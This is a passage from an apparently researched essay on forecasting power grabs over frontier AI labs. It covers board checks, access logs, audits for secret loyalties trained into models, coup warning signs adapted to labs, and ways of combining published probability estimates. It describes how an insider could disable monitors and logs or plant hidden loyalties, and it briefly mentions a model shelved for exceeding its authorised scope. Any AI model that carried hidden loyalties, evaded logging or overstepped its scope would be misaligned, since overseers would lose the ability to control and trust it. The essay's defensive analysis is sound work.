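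Others blame how the directors handled it. They gave the staff no convincing reason, told Microsoft only shortly beforehand and had no successor whom employees would accept. A board with evidence that its chief executive had tampered with a model might have kept most of the staff. Altman also made concessions, returning without a board seat and accepting an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal, and he then rejoined the board.

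The second account explains why this board lost, but it gives only modest reason for confidence in the next board. Directors who suspect a secret loyalty will probably have incomplete evidence and may be unable to publish it, so they will need employees and suppliers to trust them before the dispute starts. The reinstatement would not reach even the lowest rung of the ladder, because the employees were free to resign and the board agreed to the deal.

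Once AI does most of the research, both a company's board and its leader would depend less on staff. The board could dismiss the leader without fearing mass resignations, but the leader could also defy the board without the staff's support. The outcome might then depend on which of them could lock the other out of the computers.

### Controls on using the systems

A board can act against a leader's attempt to seize control only if it knows about the attempt. Access controls could stop the leader before the board has to act, or at least leave evidence for the board to find.

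Forethought recommends that several people approve any use of a model without guardrails, meaning one that refuses nothing. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. Staff would also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and keep copies in several places. A fingerprint can reveal tampering after training, but not a loyalty that someone trained into the model. Staff also retrain models constantly for routine research, and any run could remove the guardrails. Outsiders can read a company's approval policy but can't tell whether the approvers ever refuse a request.

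Reviewers need logs of internal use because single requests can look innocent. Someone who asks a model to find a software flaw may want to fix it or exploit it, and reviewers may be able to tell which only after seeing many sessions. In the AI Futures Project's story, the chief executive's plan depends on temporarily disabling some of the company's monitors and logs. To keep executives from altering the logs, someone they can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor, would need to hold a copy. The auditor could confirm that nobody had changed the record, but not that the company had logged every session.

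Security rules must apply to senior staff too. Under the principle of least privilege, everyone, including the chief executive, gets only the access their job requires. Suppose three independent checks would each stop half of all plots, so that one plot in eight would get past all three. If there is a 40% chance that the leader can switch off all three, 47.5% of plots would get through (40% plus an eighth of the remaining 60%). Outsiders can't tell from a written policy whether the leader has that power. Forethought suggests having a team try to reach unguarded models and insert secret loyalties under realistic conditions. A published test that started from the chief executive's access would be much better evidence than a written policy.

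Independent auditors need to do more than question the model, because questioning misses some hidden loyalties. Forethought wants them to see the model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. If a company won't give outsiders that much access, its own staff could do the full audit while outsiders did a more limited one. The public can usually verify who the auditors were, and sometimes who paid them, but has to trust their findings.

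Published rules of behaviour are the easiest check to test, because anyone can try to make a public model break them. Models kept inside the company are harder to test. The AI Futures Project imagines a chief executive who edits the internal rules so that conflicts resolve in his favour, while the public sees only a summary. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep some of their best models for internal use, possibly without ever releasing them. They propose graded access to these models, a technical team to monitor internal use and a separate board to supervise decisions about it. Companies would also give selected officials a safety document before using a model internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European AI laws and proposals and found that "deploy" could cover internal use in most of them, so regulators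 may already have some power to ask companies about it.

Whistleblowers can fill gaps in all these controls. Since January 2026, a California law has protected employees who assess catastrophic risks at frontier AI companies, and it requires the largest companies to give them an anonymous reporting channel. But the law defines catastrophe mainly by deaths and property damage, so an employee who discovered a secret plan to make a model loyal to the chief executive might have to rely on more general protections. Outsiders who read the law and a company's whistleblowing policy still can't tell whether a lack of reports means that nothing is wrong.

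In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't wait for an industry-wide agreement. Embedded evaluators could notice things a visiting auditor would miss, such as an executive asking for access that isn't logged. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can remove them, and evaluators who depend on its goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. Outsiders should check who pays the evaluators, which systems they can access and whether they can publish without permission.

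### Safeguards for a single state-run project

A government that merged the labs into one project would need to rebuild these checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to approve or block new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems. Either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Staff could also file formal dissents through a representative who kept the dissenters' names secret, and the project would have to resolve these dissents rather than just record them. Another body would plan for emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

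She also wants urgent warnings to travel quickly, following the model of the American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, that system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Speed helps if the danger is a runaway model, but if the danger is the project's director, a faster warning to the project's leadership alone would only alert the director sooner. Forethought's proposal to inform legislators from all major parties would help more in that case. The board also needs protection from the president, since members he could dismiss at will might not block him for long.

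Even a well-designed centralised project would lose the cross-checks that rival companies' models can provide. Forethought therefore advises governments against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers.

### A checklist for any lab

Forecasters can score each question below from 0 to 2. A lab gets 2 points if an outsider has confirmed the safeguard and the leader can't cancel it alone. It gets 1 point if only the company vouches for the safeguard, or if the leader can cancel it alone. It gets 0 if the safeguard is missing or if there is no evidence either way, and the forecaster should note which.

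| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| 1. Can someone other than the leader dismiss the leader? | Charters and share filings |
| 2. Do those people hold all their seats and have no money or family ties to the leader? | Lists of directors and trustees |
| 3. Would staff and suppliers keep working under a successor? | Succession plans, supply contracts and past disputes |
| 4. Do people from separate teams have to approve sensitive changes? | Auditors' reports |
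| 5. Does someone outside the company hold a copy of the logs? | Auditors' contracts |
| 6. Do access limits apply to the chief executive? | Published security tests |
| 7. Have independent auditors seen the weights, data and code? | Audit reports that state what the auditors saw |
| 8. Do the published rules also cover internal models? | The rules, and tests of internal models |
| 9. Can staff report a power grab to an outsider without losing their jobs? | The law, employment contracts and company policy |
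| 10. Can embedded evaluators publish without permission? | The evaluators' terms |

On question 1, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind score 2, while Meta and xAI score 0. Anthropic does less well on question 2. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the company used a stock exchange exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

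A total out of 20 can mislead, because the safeguards depend on one another. If a lab scores 0 on question 6, it should score no more than 1 on each of questions 4 and 5, since a leader with unlimited access may be able to bypass approvals or keep activity out of the logs. Forecasters should rescore a lab after every share sale, merger or board change. For a state-run project, they can ask the same questions first about its director and then about the head of government.

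## Which warning signs for states apply to organisations

A lab's score on that checklist shows how hard a takeover would be, but not whether anyone is attempting one. Most research on signs of an attempt concerns states. Some of those signs depend on features that companies share, such as a chain of command, while others depend on features that only countries have, such as borders.

Correlations alone can't show which warning signs apply to organisations. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?*, ran more than three million regressions on monthly data from 164 countries to see which of 66 proposed causes were still correlated with coups when they varied the other factors in the model. Slow economic growth, earlier coups, government crises and purges were, but income, democracy and the features of the armed forces were not. Faster population growth was also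 consistently correlated with fewer coups, although the only earlier study had found the opposite. This doesn't imply that a lab becomes safer by hiring faster, because a warning sign is useful for labs only if the reason it works in a state also exists in a lab.

### Why expectations decide open takeovers

Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers want to join the winning side, drawing on 471 coup attempts and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He calls this a coordination game. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. Plotters with more soldiers can therefore lose if those soldiers expect the other side to win. In Moscow in August 1991, Boris Yeltsin's supporters spread the idea that troops were deserting the plotters, who then doubted their own men and called off the attack on parliament.

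Singh also found that coups by senior officers succeed more often, because senior officers have more control over what others believe. In one method Davidson described to AXRP, the plotters call a meeting of top commanders, announce that everyone present has already agreed to the coup, and count on nobody objecting.

An executive could do much the same at an all-staff meeting by announcing that the board had approved a new arrangement. Employees can use the same logic against a board. When most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave in 2023, each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign.

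Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts Singh's general theory but thinks it relies too heavily on Ghana, which supplied seven of Singh's eight detailed cases. In Tokyo in 1936, the rebel officers had sympathisers among the generals until the emperor ordered the army to crush them, after which no one with influence could support them. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels claimed victory from a captured television station, but the president's video call undercut the claim.

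Both objections are stronger for companies. Employees can message each other and call journalists, so someone would soon challenge a false announcement. Companies are also subject to outside courts. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and a Delaware court can rule quickly on who validly holds office. Staff, banks and cloud suppliers would then know whose instructions to follow.

Singh's theory applies only when the people seizing control need others to cooperate, so warning signs based on coordination are of little use for forecasting a seizure by a chief executive who secretly trains models to serve him.

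### Signs that carry over

Purges are among the better-supported warning signs for states. The monthly chance of a coup attempt averaged at most 1%, and in Gassebner and colleagues' regressions, each additional purge in a year went with a rise of about 0.45 percentage points in that chance. Officers who expect to lose their jobs may attempt a coup first. In a lab, the greater worry is that a leader is removing people who could object.

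There is some evidence from companies too. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, studied directors outside company management. Their sample covered 16,497 directors at 2,282 firms from 1999 to 2010, according to CFA Institute (2017). They estimated each director's chance of staying another year from facts such as age, attendance and other board seats, and counted a departure as a surprise if that chance was more than 75%. Firms with surprise departures, but not those with expected ones, were more likely to correct their published accounts and to face securities fraud lawsuits over the next 12 months.

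When a firm does badly after directors leave, their departure may have caused the trouble, or they may have left because they saw it coming. Fahlenbrach and colleagues tested this by looking at firms whose directors had died. Those firms did no worse afterwards, which suggests that the directors who chose to leave had seen trouble coming.

These were mostly accounting problems, not seizures of power. Directors also leave because they find better jobs or lack time, and the reasons they give are unreliable. Jeffrey Skilling cited personal reasons when he resigned as Enron's chief executive in August 2001, less than four months before the company went bankrupt. Dismissals can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, after he had sent the board a memo about weak security. He linked the two, while the company said his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

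Rival chains of command are harder to interpret. Many rulers set up presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's control, a practice called counterbalancing. *Preventing Coups d’état* (De Bruin 2018) found that coups against such rulers are less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers have a reason to resist. But counterbalancing did not reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) explains that counterbalancing can cause resentment in the army.

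A lab's security team or outside evaluators could act as a rival force. Going by De Bruin's findings, they would be most useful if they had their own reasons to resist, such as pay and careers that the chief executive doesn't control. A leader who expects to lose power to new monitors has a reason to act before they arrive, so the months before embedded evaluators start work deserve extra attention. This is only an analogy, since De Bruin studied traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States. Most labs that add a safety team also do so because they are growing.

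In a lab, the more worrying version of this sign is a private unit that answers only to the leader. A presidential guard protects a president from the army, but a research team whose work isn't recorded in the normal logs could let a chief executive secretly alter a model. Such a team may have an innocent purpose, such as protecting an invention or preparing to buy another company, but it is much more suspicious if the board doesn't know about it.

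Succession disputes are a warning sign in organisations as well as states because ambitious people in both compare acting now with waiting. In *Countering Coups*, Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found that dictators with formal succession rules face fewer coup attempts, since members of the elite who expect to gain by waiting have less reason to plot. Cause and effect could also be reversed, as a dictator may accept such rules only once he feels safe, but the result held when Frantz and Stein used statistical methods meant to address this.

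In a company, deputies may start recruiting allies if nobody knows who would succeed the leader. But boards often keep succession plans private so that competitors don't hire the chosen successor and disappointed candidates don't resign. The lack of a public plan is therefore a weak warning sign, and two executives giving staff conflicting orders would be a much stronger one.

Control of information carries over directly from Singh's account. A leader might stop employees from contacting directors, close all-staff channels, or punish people who speak to outsiders. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024, after press reports. Labs have good reasons for secrecy, since foreign intelligence services want their weights and competitors want their methods. Dividing a project so that few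 people understand all of it is ordinary security practice, but protecting secrets from spies doesn't require hiding them from the board or its auditors.

### Signs that change form

For an organisation, the counterpart of a recession is a loss of funding. Gassebner and colleagues' estimates imply that a ten-point fall in economic growth raises the monthly chance of a coup attempt by about 0.15 percentage points, a third of the effect of one purge. Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan found a similar pattern in companies. In their study of 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009, boards dismissed more chief executives when the whole industry did badly, which a chief executive can hardly control. A fall in industry performance from the 90th percentile to the 10th doubled the chance of a forced departure.

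Those dismissals were lawful. The danger is that a lab short of money may be unable to refuse a rescuer who wants control. There was little sign of this in September 2026, when Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company may raise money because it is growing fast rather than running out, so the terms reveal more than the amount. An emergency loan that gives the lender a veto over model releases would be a much stronger warning sign than a large sale of shares.

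For an organisation, the equivalent of a past coup is a past boardroom fight. Countries that had already had a coup were about 1.3 percentage points more likely to face a coup attempt in a given month than other countries in the same region. This association disappeared when Gassebner and colleagues compared each country only with itself over time. They attribute this to how rarely a country's record changes from "no coup" to "at least one". Lasting weaknesses in a country might also have caused both its first coup and the later ones.

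A boardroom fight could make another more or less likely. A successful dismissal shows directors that they can remove a leader, while a failed one may frighten them and let the leader choose friendlier directors. No one has measured which effect is stronger at AI companies, and two recent cases, OpenAI in 2023 and Nvidia in 2026, are too few to tell. Boards also dismiss chief executives for ordinary reasons such as poor results. Lucian Taylor estimated that large American companies dismiss about 2% of their chief executives each year.

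Government crises had the most consistent effect of the additional factors that Gassebner and colleagues tested. In a lab, the nearest equivalent is an emergency in which the leader asks for exceptions to the rules. In 1999, Enron's board waived its code of conduct so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with the company and later helped to hide its debts. A genuine cyberattack may also require someone to bypass normal approvals for a few days, so exceptions should have an end date.

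Forecasters should look for warning signs before a crisis begins. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh said that some plotters convincingly explained their coup as a response to an elected leader's undemocratic behaviour, but he later learned that they had started plotting years earlier.

### Signs to leave out

Infant mortality, a stand-in for poverty and weak government, has no equivalent in a lab.

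Regime type seems more promising, but the Task Force model's scoring would give false reassurance if applied to companies. A company with one controlling shareholder looks a little like an autocracy, and the model rates full autocracies as relatively safe because their governments seldom fall. A founder who can't be removed may be similarly secure, but that also leaves nobody to stop the founder from misusing the company's AI models.

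Wars in neighbouring countries are a warning sign for states because fighters, weapons and refugees cross borders. When one lab has a dispute, nothing comparable spreads to other labs, although some staff may change employers. There is also no good reason to expect one lab's coup to inspire another, since research cited by Gassebner and colleagues found no contagion even between countries. All these signs are still relevant to a forecast about the state that hosts a lab, with the limits already described for rich countries.

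### Saboteurs and fraudsters

Research on insider threats covers people who attack their own employer. In 2005 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme examined 49 cases in which insiders had sabotaged computer systems. Most of the saboteurs had planned ahead, and most had a grievance over an event at work, such as a dismissal. Colleagues or managers had often noticed worrying behaviour beforehand.

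The study included only people who had caused damage. Many employees resent a manager or lose a promotion without sabotaging anything, and unless someone counts them, nobody can say how much a grievance should change a forecast. Many of the saboteurs were former employees seeking revenge, whereas a senior researcher who wants power and is happy at work might show none of these signs.

Corporate fraud is a better match for a plot by executives, because the people responsible can hide the evidence. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light, based on the closer scrutiny that Arthur Andersen's former clients faced after the accounting firm collapsed in 2002. In an earlier study of 216 alleged frauds, they found that employees, journalists and industry regulators did more to expose them than investors and auditors.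 If most frauds stay hidden even though auditors check companies' accounts every year, a lab's clean record is only weak evidence that nobody there is plotting.

### Signs with no counterpart in states

In mid-2025 Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* included a question about what to measure. Davidson said he didn't have an amazing answer, but he named these indicators:

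- the gap in capability between the top labs, and between them and open-source models
- how widely companies share their best capabilities with the public or with trusted institutions, such as political parties and parts of government
- the revenue and value of individual AI companies
- how far the government and the army have automated their work, and how well the AI systems resist illegal orders
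- whether the public, the courts or Congress can see how companies and officials use dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design
- whether anyone oversees AI companies' work with military contractors
- the usual measures of democratic health, along with censorship and surveillance.

Much of his concern came instead from expecting AI to improve quickly while companies and the president faced few constraints. He thought the most important thing to watch was probably how good AI had become at AI research.

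Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, by its own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. The rise is harder to dismiss than the level, provided the company rated both months in the same way. OpenAI also announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. But its agents had needed human help on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

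AI agents did less well in an independent test. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

A rising share of research done by AI matters because a plotter would need fewer accomplices, but it is no evidence of a plot, since every lab wants faster and cheaper research. The number of accomplices needed may not fall gradually. Davidson told the Future of Life Institute that there is a sharp change when AI can fully replace people, because until then a leader still depends on those who work alongside it. A rise in the share from 26% to 50% might make little difference if the same ten engineers still reviewed every training run, while a fall from ten reviewers to one could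 make a great deal of difference even if the share stayed the same. No lab is known to publish how many people review its training runs.

A growing gap between internal and released models would give insiders capabilities that nobody else could match or test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. The same model had produced a result that the company announced the previous month, so the gap was at least several weeks. Labs have good reasons to hold models back. OpenAI had just shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Stix and colleagues add a commercial reason, since a lab that keeps its best model to itself can use it to get further ahead. A careful lab and a secretive one may therefore have equally large gaps.

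Restricted access raises a similar problem. OpenAI said in September that only a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, and Google limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon. Preventing misuse is a sound reason for both restrictions, so a forecaster should look at who has access. If only the chief executive's staff and one security agency can use a model, they have an advantage that they would not have if several agencies, outside researchers and legislators from both parties could use it too.

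If one lab pulled ahead, rivals' models would provide less protection. On 7 September, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's index of model capability, with 53 points each. By 29 September, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best model with public weights. The lead changed within weeks, which is reassuring, but the index covers only released models and could miss a much larger lead inside a company.

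A large lead might simply reflect better researchers, more chips or the way the test was set up. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of interactive puzzles, gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's tools for managing the model's memory. A forecaster should take a lead seriously only if it appears on several independent tests and lasts for months.

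When safety staff leave, a company loses people who might notice a plot or refuse to help with it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. Giving up those shares suggests he was sincere, but his warning was about AI itself rather than anyone seizing control of it. Many others leave because they are tired, have a better offer or want to start a company. After Anthropic's stock market listing, some employees may also be rich enough to stop working.

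The research on directors suggests a way to allow for this. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and normally loses 15 a year. If each decides independently whether to leave, the chance of losing 25 or more in a year is less than 1%. A loss that large would need an explanation, though the explanation could be a new competitor offering higher pay. Twelve departures would be unremarkable but could still matter if they included everyone with access to the training logs.

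In the table below, "moderate" means systematic research supports the sign in a related setting, "weak" means the support comes from individual cases or a loose analogy, and "untested" means only a plausible argument supports it. No sign rates higher than moderate, because nobody has been able to test any of them on a seizure of AI development.

| Sign | Mechanism | What outsiders can observe | Evidence |
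|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers dismissed or leaving unexpectedly | Fewer people can object, or they foresee trouble | Directors' departures; staff departures less reliably | Moderate |
| New rival overseers | Some people gain a reason to resist; others may act before losing power | Usually announced | Moderate for military coups |
| Private unit under the leader | The leader can act without normal checks | Rarely anything | Weak |
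| Succession dispute | Acting first seems better than waiting | Public quarrels, but not private plans | Moderate for dictatorships |
| Control of information | Plotters shape what others expect | Leaks, contracts and complaints | Weak |
| Loss of funding | The lab can't refuse a rescuer's terms | Company filings and loan terms | Weak; moderate for lawful dismissals |
| Past boardroom fight | Shows that removing a leader can work, or that it can fail | Usually public | Weak; direction unclear |
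| Emergency exceptions | The leader gains powers that outlast the crisis | Sometimes, in board records or lawsuits | Weak |
| Insider with a grievance | Resentment leads to sabotage | Little; colleagues see more | Weak; no comparison group |
| Gap between internal and released models | Insiders have capabilities that others can't match | Only what the company discloses | Untested |
| More research done by AI | A plotter needs fewer accomplices | Companies' own figures and a few outside tests | Untested |
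| Restricted access to the best systems | A few people gain an exclusive advantage | The restriction, but not always who has access | Untested |
| One lab pulling ahead | Rivals' models can no longer check its own | Scores of released models | Untested |
| Safety staff leaving | Fewer people can notice a plot or refuse to help | Public resignations, but rarely total numbers | Weak |

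## Turning the evidence into a probability

A forecaster who has a base rate and a list of warning signs still has to combine them into a probability. Published estimates from researchers, forecasting sites and markets range from 2% to 40%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the event being forecast, so a forecaster has to check the question behind each estimate before using it.

### What the published estimates measure

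On the AXRP podcast, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, called the number "very made up", and gave AI systems themselves roughly the same chance of taking over. He did not specify a period. He told the Future of Life Institute that the chance of a coup was 10% over the next 30 years, and would be perhaps 2% without AI. He gave no number for the next five years, but said he would see no risk that soon unless AI research was likely to speed up sharply once AI could do it.

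These figures fit the historical record fairly well. Spread evenly, 2% over 30 years is 0.07% a year, close to the 0.05% that the Jeffreys method gives for successful coups in rich democracies. The 10% works out at 0.35% a year, so Davidson's adjustment for AI multiplies the risk by about five. But he expects the risk to be higher while a country automates its government and army, and thinks it could then fall sharply if the new systems refuse to help anyone seize power.

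The AI Futures Project considered only the company route, and a more extreme result. Its team members guessed the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become, in effect, dictator of the world, assuming that AI systems don't take over themselves. Their guesses range from 2% to 20%, and would be higher if they also covered small groups of plotters. To get an unconditional probability, a forecaster multiplies by the chance that AI doesn't take over. The range becomes 1.8% to 18% with Davidson's 10% chance of an AI takeover, and 1% to 10% with a 50% chance.

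*The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They assumed that someone in the United States would develop the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold, and would do so by 2035. On average, they gave a 34% chance that the system would come from a government-led project, defined as one in which the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. Their average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%.

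Most of that 34% is for outcomes that don't involve seizure. The participants gave 14% to a consortium of labs led by the government, 9% to a single private contractor and 4% to a government laboratory. They gave 4% to the nationalisation of a company midway through the work, and 3% to legal compulsion. Even these last two could be lawful. If one in ten such cases were unlawful (an illustrative figure), the chance of an unlawful government takeover of this kind would be 0.7%, about a fiftieth of the original 34%.

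Forecasting sites and markets use looser wording. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers the period before 2029. The forecast was 20% in November 2025, with 82 forecasters, and 23% in June 2026, with 111. The exchange Kalshi offers a real-money contract on whether the government takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company* (2026) listed the contract at 37% in March 2026, and Octagon AI listed it at 40% about a month later.

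Kalshi's extra year explains only part of the gap. Extending the Metaculus forecast to the end of 2029 at the same yearly rate would raise it to about 30%. The Kalshi contract would also pay out if the government lawfully took over a small, bankrupt AI firm. Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* stood at 14%, though hardly anyone had traded on it. It sounds closer to the model question, but its rules also count receivership, in which a court appoints someone to run a company, and nationalisation by law.

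Other forecasts are only indirectly relevant. On Metaculus, 59 forecasters gave a 6% chance that an AI company would be a military power five years after AGI (will_aldred, 2024), but a chief executive could take over a company's AI without acquiring an army. FutureSearch (2026), which uses AI to make its forecasts, gave a 20% chance that the government would own a stake in Anthropic by January 2027, but that would be an ordinary investment if the company agreed.

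Forecasts of ordinary coups can measure the opposite of what a forecaster wants to know. Russia stood at 25% on Metaculus' *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* That is mainly the chance that someone removes its president, whereas Davidson worries that the president could use AI to make himself impossible to remove.

| Source | Estimate | Event and deadline | Main difference from the model question |
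|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, to the Future of Life Institute | 10% | AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years | Concerns control of a country |
| AI Futures Project | 2–20% | Chief executive becomes dictator; no deadline | Assumes that AI doesn't take over |
| *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* | 34% | Government-led project builds a system that speeds up AI research tenfold | Counts lawful projects; assumes the system arrives in the US by 2035 |
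| Metaculus | 23% | US government control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | Asks about control, whether lawful or not |
| Kalshi, reported by Octagon AI | 40% | Operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | Counts lawful takeovers and minor companies |
| Manifold | 14% | Functional control of Anthropic by the end of 2027 | Counts lawful takeovers |
| will_aldred | 6% | AI company is a military power five years after AGI | Requires military power |
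| FutureSearch | 20% | Government stake in Anthropic by January 2027 | Requires no control |

Averaging the estimates in this table would produce a meaningless number. A forecaster can use any one of them only after adding the missing probabilities, such as the chance that a government takeover would be unlawful.

### How Davidson reached 10%

Davidson explained his figure to AXRP by describing which developments he expects and which he doubts. He thinks it fairly likely that only a few companies will develop superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that a government could gain a lot of control over how it is used if it tried. He also expects chief executives to want somewhat more power. He thinks Elon Musk already uses AI to seek it, by changing the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok so that it promotes political views Musk likes.

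Davidson is less sure about two further steps. An executive would have to decide on something as extreme as a secret loyalty before anyone had put checks in place, and the plan would then have to work. He gave each step about 40%, or 16% for both. The earlier steps are likely but not certain. Davidson's overall estimate of roughly 10% implies a joint chance of about 63% for them, though he did not give that figure himself.

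While explaining this, he began to think the answer should be higher. A head of government could also attempt a coup, so perhaps he should add the probabilities of the two routes. If each had a 10% chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%. But both routes depend on fast AI progress and weak oversight. If they tend to succeed in the same circumstances, the combined chance is closer to 10%.

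The two doubtful steps affect the estimate more than how he combines the routes. If both had a probability of 20%, the company route would fall from 10% to 2.5%, and if both were at 60%, it would rise to 23%. Few people could confidently say which of these numbers is right.

The tenfold range at the AI Futures Project could arise in the same way. Its scenario requires controllable goals, unreliable audits, a clear leader among the companies and a willing chief executive. Illustrative chances of 60%, 50%, 40% and 15% give a product of 1.8%, while 80%, 75%, 70% and 50% give 21%. Two people who disagree only moderately about most of these conditions could therefore be at opposite ends of the range.

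### Where each method fails at small probabilities

Multiplying conditional steps, as Davidson did, makes a forecaster spell out how the event would happen. But the number of steps can affect the answer, because people hesitate to call any step 95% certain and that caution compounds. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, while ten at 60% give 0.6%. A forecaster can make almost any event look negligible by splitting it into enough steps. To check for this, the forecaster can describe the same route in three steps and again in six, and look for the reason if the answers differ much.

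A forecaster who updates odds with likelihood ratios starts from a base rate instead of a story. When the resulting probability is small, it is almost proportional to both the base rate and the combined ratio, so if either is twice too high, the result is nearly twice too high. Rare events also leave researchers with little data for estimating the ratios. Raising a base rate of 0.2% to a probability of 50% would take a combined ratio of 499, and nobody could show from a handful of cases that a set of signs was that strong.

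Structured group elicitation collects many people's judgements under fixed rules. The workshop on government-led projects used the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Participants study the evidence, discuss their estimates and revise them, and the organisers then combine the results without requiring agreement. The organisers also supplied data on 35 American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects among them but only 23% of past AI developments, so participants still had to choose a reference class. The professional forecasters' final estimates averaged 28% and the policy experts' averaged 40%. Participants changed their estimates little after discussion, since their initial estimates explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones.

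When the probabilities are very small, the rule for combining them can decide the result. Suppose ten people say 0.1% and an eleventh says 10%. The mean is 1% and the median is 0.1%. The eleventh person may know something the others don't, or may use 10% to mean "unlikely".

It is also hard to find out who is good at estimating small probabilities. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa*, 69 forecasters gave a 28% chance of a successful coup within six months, and soldiers then took power in Madagascar. One result is weak evidence of forecasting skill, but a few dozen questions with similar forecasts would show whether such events happen about 28% of the time. A reader suggested in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that a contest with *n* questions can't test probabilities much smaller than 5/*n*. By that rule of thumb, testing forecasts of 0.2%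 would take about 2,500 questions.

Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence of accuracy than checking their forecasts against outcomes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compares two AI forecasting systems on a question that nobody can check until 2040. The systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 5% to 10%. All three may be right, or they may have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake.

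Prediction markets reward accurate forecasts, but traders earn little by correcting small errors. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within three years, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens trades at 4 cents. Someone who bets against it pays 96 cents and will almost certainly get $1 back, for an expected gain of about 1% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest, a savings account may do better, so the price can stay too high for years. On Kalshi's contract, "yes" cost 40 cents and "no" cost 62 cents. Together they cost two cents more than the $1 they pay out, which is twice the value of a 1% chance of winning $1.

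Thin trading makes the problem worse. Octagon AI counted only 419 contracts traded, each paying out $1. The price fell nine points on 16 April 2026 and rose nine points two days later, and no news explained either move. Traders betting on an illegal seizure of power must also consider whether the exchange could still pay them afterwards.

### A forecast for 2027 from a base rate

A manageable example is the model question restricted to 2027 and the four American developers on its list. Will anyone unlawfully seize the most advanced AI development of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI that year and hold it for at least seven consecutive days?

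All the inputs that follow are illustrative. This example starts with a yearly base rate of 0.2%, within the range of 0.05% to 2% that the historical record supports for the United States. A forecaster could also get 0.2% by multiplying the lowest rate in that range by four to allow for AI. As odds, 0.2% is 1 to 499.

Suppose the forecaster has seen three signs: the president has dismissed officials who investigate misconduct, filled senior posts with personal loyalists, and refused to obey some court orders. Each sign has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the signs were independent, their joint ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. The odds would become 27 to 499, or a 5.1% chance.

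These signs are not independent, because a president who dislikes limits on his power might do all three without planning to seize anything. Once the first sign has appeared, the second is less surprising and is weaker evidence of a seizure. Suppose the second sign appears in 60% of the years before a seizure and 20% of other years, a ratio of 3. Among years with the first sign, those figures might be 84% and 60%, a ratio of 1.4. If the first sign also has a ratio of 3, and the third has a ratio of 1.2 once the first two are present, the joint ratio is 3 × 1.4 × 1.2, or about 5.

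| How the forecaster treats the signs | Joint ratio | Odds | Chance in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 1 | 1 to 499 | 0.2% |
| Assumes heavy overlap | 5 | 5 to 499 | 1.0% |
| Assumes moderate overlap | 10 | 10 to 499 | 2.0% |
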